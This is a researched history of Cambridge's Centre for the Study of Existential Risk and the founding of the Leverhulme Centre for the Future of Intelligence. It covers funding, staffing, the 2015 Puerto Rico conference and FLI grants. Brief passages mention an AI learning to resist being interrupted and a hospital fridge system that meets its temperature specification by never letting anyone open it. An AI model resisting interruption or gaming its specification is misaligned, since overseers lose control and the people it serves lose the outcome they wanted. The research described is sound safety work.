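CSER's slow start drew criticism from Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compared AI safety organisations each year on the Effective Altruism Forum. In December 2016 Larks found no published research on CSER's website and called it "somewhat disappointing" that the centre "has not produced any public-facing research over the course of multiple years". A year later Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that CSER had only had researchers since autumn 2015, and he later added that most of the staff had started in mid-2016.

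The publication dates of the first hires' work support him:

| Researcher | Started | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avin | September 2015 | Classification of catastrophic risks | Accepted February 2018 |
| Liu | October 2015 | Decision theory, with Gaifman | 2017 |
| Liu | October 2015 | *Heart of DARCness*, with Price | 2019 |
| Wintle | February 2016 | Scan of biological engineering | November 2017 |

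Larks was therefore wrong to count the years before 2015 against CSER's research. Larks also slightly overstated the criticism, because CSER's summer 2016 update had already listed one published paper by Wintle and Sutherland on methods for scanning and expert judgement.

But the late start has no bearing on Larks's other request, that CSER put work online before journals accepted it. CSER said in 2016 that it had papers under review and could not share them publicly. Most of the delay to Avin's paper came before peer review. It reached the journal *Futures* in May 2017, 20 months after he arrived, and the journal accepted it less than nine months later. A draft could have gone online well before then, as *Heart of DARCness* did by the end of 2017.

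Larks also compared output with cost. CSER spent around £750,000 a year in 2017, while the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American group, spent about $117,000 and published a good deal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CSER, since Larks concentrated on AI and CSER also worked on biology, the environment and law. Larks worried in 2018 that this "somewhat eclectic" choice of topics might make CSER less effective. The topics varied partly because CSER had invited candidates to propose their own projects in 2015.

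By then the volume of work was no longer much of an issue. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk six month report*, from late 2018, counted twelve papers in half a year. Larks agreed that CSER had published more in 2018 than before and that timing might explain the earlier shortage. Ó hÉigeartaigh responded with a list of 14 publications that Larks's review had not covered.

### The researchers and CSER since then

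Avin stayed at CSER for several years and also advised on an add-on for the strategy game *Civilization V* that introduced the dangers of advanced AI. Wintle may have returned to Australia, since the University of Melbourne's staff directory includes the paper by Avin and colleagues. The Centre for Science and Policy's undated list of CSER members, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, was online in August 2026. It includes Beard, Rhodes and Weitzdörfer from the 2016 intake, and Ó hÉigeartaigh as a research affiliate and former executive director, but none of the first three hires.

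The list has 18 names, or 13 without the affiliates and visitors, which roughly matches the full-time team of 14 that CSER gave on its website in early 2025. The centre has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023. It now also has an assistant professor of global risk and resilience, Charlotte Hammer. Assistant professors at Cambridge normally teach as well as do research, whereas the posts CSER advertised in 2015 were fixed-term research jobs.

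## How did CSER's work on AI lead to a separate centre?

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) began as a proposal that CSER and CRASSH developed for a competition to set up new research centres. The Leverhulme Trust announced the competition in December 2014, and a year later Cambridge announced that it had won. In between, CSER helped organise an AI conference in Puerto Rico, which clearly led to a grant that CSER won a share of. The evidence that the conference led to CFI is much weaker, although many of the same people were involved in both.

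### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came, including the founders of DeepMind, Google's general counsel, several economists, and people who had warned about AI for years, such as Yudkowsky. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to identify research that could help people gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls".

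Tallinn, who had co-founded both FLI and CSER, paid for the event, and CSER gave organisational support, as CSER (2015) reported that month. None of the eleven scientists on the organising committee worked at CSER, though two of its members, Russell and Shanahan, spoke there later that year.

FLI kept journalists out and asked everyone to follow the Chatham House Rule, which here meant not sharing another person's talk or remarks without permission. This probably made it easier for company researchers to discuss the dangers of their own work. It also left no public record of what CSER's people said in the discussions, although Tallinn and many other speakers let FLI post their slides.

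The sessions covered the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, law and ethics, and whether an "intelligence explosion" was possible. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would design better AI systems, which would design better ones still, until they far surpassed people. Tallinn spoke in the session on this topic, alongside Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Elon Musk. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh attended, but the Future of Life Institute's programme does not list either as a speaker or panellist. Its participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), does not include Rees.

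The conference produced an open letter and a paper on research priorities. The letter's signatories argued that AI had become successful enough for researchers to work on making it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and that this work could start immediately. In one of its examples, FLI distinguished verification (proving that a system meets its specification) from validity (making sure that the specification doesn't lead to unwanted behaviour). If engineers built a system to keep a hospital's vaccines cold, they might prove that the temperature would never rise above 5°C, but then find that the system achieved this by never letting anyone open the fridge.

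CSER later said that thousands of research leaders had signed the letter, and cited it as evidence that CSER had helped establish the field of long-term AI safety. The letter made the subject more respectable. But it was a call for more research rather than for any limit on AI, so a scientist at an AI company could sign it without giving up much.

### The joint centre with Oxford

By 15 January Musk, who was also an adviser to CSER, had given FLI $10 million for research grants. FLI offered about $6 million of this in its first competition, and nearly 300 teams applied.

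Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, thought there were more good proposals than FLI could afford and added $1,186,000. The extra money also let FLI support shorter projects and still use all of Musk's money, which it had to spend at $2 million a year for three years. Without it, if $500,000 of the first year's money went to one-year projects, for example, the same amount would go unspent in each of the next two years.

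FLI announced 37 awards at the start of July. The largest was $1.5 million (about £1 million) for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which became known as the Strategic AI Research Centre. This grant was the only award for a centre and came to about a fifth of the total.

Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, and Musk advised CSER, so there was an obvious risk of favouritism. But FLI used a panel of expert reviewers, and Open Philanthropy staff who attended its final meeting concluded that it had chosen proposals for their quality, without unduly favouring people already working on AI safety. The staff were not entirely neutral, because Open Philanthropy was paying for some of the grants, but they criticised FLI on other matters, including its communication with applicants.

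The centre's purpose was to develop policies for governments and companies to adopt before AI systems exceeded human abilities in most areas. In their abstract, published in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the applicants argued that policy had often come after a powerful technology was already in use, as with nuclear fission. They argued that safety strategies for AI might take decades to put in place, so it would be too late to start once the technology arrived. This is a good argument for starting early, but starting early makes the work harder. The applicants promised to "test" policies for a technology that did not exist, and it is unclear how they could have done so except by studying earlier technologies or running exercises.

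FLI had asked applicants for centre grants to compare possible policies by criteria such as whether anyone could check compliance, how much the policy would reduce risk, and whether it would hold back useful technology. These criteria can conflict. A limit on hardware may be easier to check than a limit on software, because an inspector can count the machines in a building but anyone can copy a program. The hardware limit might also stop a lot of harmless research.

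It is unclear how the two universities divided the money, but most of the work seems to have taken place at Oxford. Bostrom was the grant's named investigator, and said in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that it would "enable Oxford to expand its research". That December, Sandberg's *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* (2015) advertised three of the joint centre's posts at Oxford. One was on the "control problem", the technical problem of keeping a very capable AI under control, and the others were on policy and strategy. CSER planned to recruit one AI policy postdoc the following spring.

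The centre's early output was also mainly Oxford's. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, listed three papers from April 2016:

- Bostrom wrote about the consequences of openness in AI development, including its effect on races between developers.
- Toby Ord drafted a paper on what people working on AI could learn from the development of the atomic bomb.
- Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied how to design a learning system that would not learn to resist when a person interrupted it.

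The centre also ran two workshops, both in Oxford. Kumar listed only one Cambridge activity, which was setting up CFI.

The joint centre's main successor was the Governance of AI Program, or GovAI, which Bostrom directed with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Around 2018, one of its researchers, Jade Leung, said that the program did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". That fell short of the grant's original aim, although FHI and CSER had by then made some broader recommendations in their report on malicious uses of AI. GovAI continued after FHI closed in 2024. In its report for 2025, GovAI said that it had taken on its largest group yet of year-long visitors and had a new office in London.

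### The Leverhulme competition

On 10 December 2014, three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, the Leverhulme Trust announced that it would fund new research centres with up to £10 million each over ten years. Its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) invited bold, "disruptive" ideas that could transform the understanding of a topic important to society. The trust expected centres to combine several disciplines and was willing to support fairly risky research. This suited CSER well after the European Research Council had rejected it.

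Each university could lead only one bid, so proposals first competed within their own university. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a research officer at another British university described choosing one of ten proposals and sending "nine letters of condolence". The officer also understood that a proposed centre could have no equivalent anywhere in the world. That might have been a problem for a Cambridge bid on the future of AI, because FHI already studied much the same subject at Oxford. Cambridge included FHI as a partner, which may have helped. The limit of one bid applied only to the leading university, so Oxford could join and still lead its own bid.

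Cambridge announced on 3 December 2015 that the bid had succeeded. The University of Cambridge (2015) credited Ó hÉigeartaigh with helping to develop the proposal, and Price said that such an ambitious bid would have been impossible without CRASSH. Price became CFI's director, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge specialist in machine learning, as his deputy. Bostrom would lead the work at Oxford, Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

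The full £10 million would give CFI an average of £1 million a year, shared among four universities, compared with £600,000 a year from CSER's Templeton grant. The length of the grant was probably as important as its size. CSER's Templeton researchers had less than three years of funding, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped a ten-year centre would help make AI safety a field in which talented people could have "lasting careers". He expected about ten new postdoctoral posts, most likely from April 2017.

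### Why CFI was separate from CSER

*Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (CSER, 2015) described CFI as a "stand-alone centre" that would work closely with CSER. CFI seems to have been made separate mainly because its subject was broader. CSER's AI work was about catastrophic risk and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), CFI would keep the safe long-term development of AI "at its core" but would also study nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons, and the opportunities that AI might bring.

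| | CSER | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | AI, biotechnology, geoengineering and others | AI |
| Effects of AI | Mainly catastrophic risks | Benefits and harms of any size |
| Time | Mainly long-term | Short-term and long-term |

For example, an autonomous drone that mistook a bus for an army lorry might kill 40 people. That would be far too small a disaster to count as an ETR, but a natural subject for CFI. There were also practical reasons for a separate centre, since the trust was paying for new centres and a partnership of four universities would have fitted awkwardly inside CSER.

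The broader remit allows researchers to study problems that already exist, and is likely to attract more computer scientists and social scientists because they don't first have to accept that AI might cause human extinction. But urgent problems can crowd out larger, more distant ones.

Another of FLI's 2015 grants went to a team studying a similar choice within AI safety research. The team pointed out that people tend to be "near-sighted" and better at answering questions close at hand. But it also argued that short-term work must be done now or not at all, while more people can join the long-term work later. How to divide the effort therefore depends partly on when very capable AI will arrive, which nobody knew in 2015.

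### Did the conference lead to CFI?

Four of CFI's five leaders had been in Puerto Rico:

| Leader | Part in the conference | Link with CSER before the award |
|---|---|---|
| Huw Price | Participant | Co-founder |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Not on the participant list | Unclear |
| Nick Bostrom | Speaker | Joint bid for European funding in 2013 |
| Murray Shanahan | Organiser and panellist | Seminar in February 2015 |
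| Stuart Russell | Organiser and speaker | Public lecture in May 2015 |

Ó hÉigeartaigh came closest to directly stating a link between the conference and CFI when he wrote that CFI was "building on" the "Puerto Rico Agenda". This shows that the conference influenced what CFI planned to study, but not that anyone thought of the bid there or that the partners agreed to work together because of it. In its press release, the university described CFI as a response to the trust's call and did not mention Puerto Rico.

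The overlap in people is also weak evidence, because few senior academics worked on the long-term effects of AI in 2015 and FLI had invited many of them. Toby Ord and Margaret Boden, who spoke at CSER later that year, had also been at the Puerto Rico conference. Price and Bostrom already knew each other before the conference, having applied together for European funding two years earlier.

The conference may have mattered more for Russell and Shanahan, who gave their talks at CSER after it. It took place just after the trust opened its competition, when it would have been convenient to look for partners. But this is a guess based on the dates, and the bid could easily have happened without the conference.

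The link between the conference and the FLI grant is much firmer. Musk attended the conference and gave the money within days, and FLI used it for a competition based on the conference's research priorities. Open Philanthropy praised the conference for leading to "a decisive result".

### CFI since 2016

CFI opened in October 2016 and later joined the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and other organisations. CSER continued to work on AI. It already had Liu's research on decision theory, and it later set up a joint programme with CFI, AI: Futures and Responsibility, on how to make AI's long-term effects safe and beneficial. CSER sought postdocs for the programme in an undated advert, *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*.

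The two centres now both belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute supports research and teaching on how technology changes societies and the environment, and encourages its three centres to work together. CSER is still recruiting as part of the institute. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026) advertised a CSER post with a closing date in May 2026 and a contract until July 2029.

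If the trust's ten-year grant began when CFI opened, it was due to end in October 2026. It is unclear whether the trust agreed to extend the grant, or what has replaced the money. The University of Cambridge still described CFI as a Leverhulme-funded centre with partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley in an undated job advert. The post was on a programme with the University of Bonn on designing fair and sustainable AI, so CFI had at least taken on work beyond the original partnership.

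The trust's next competition for research centres opens in February 2027, with outline bids due that June. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* confirms that Glasgow can again lead only one bid. If Cambridge has the same limit and CFI is eligible to apply, CFI may first have to win another internal competition at Cambridge.
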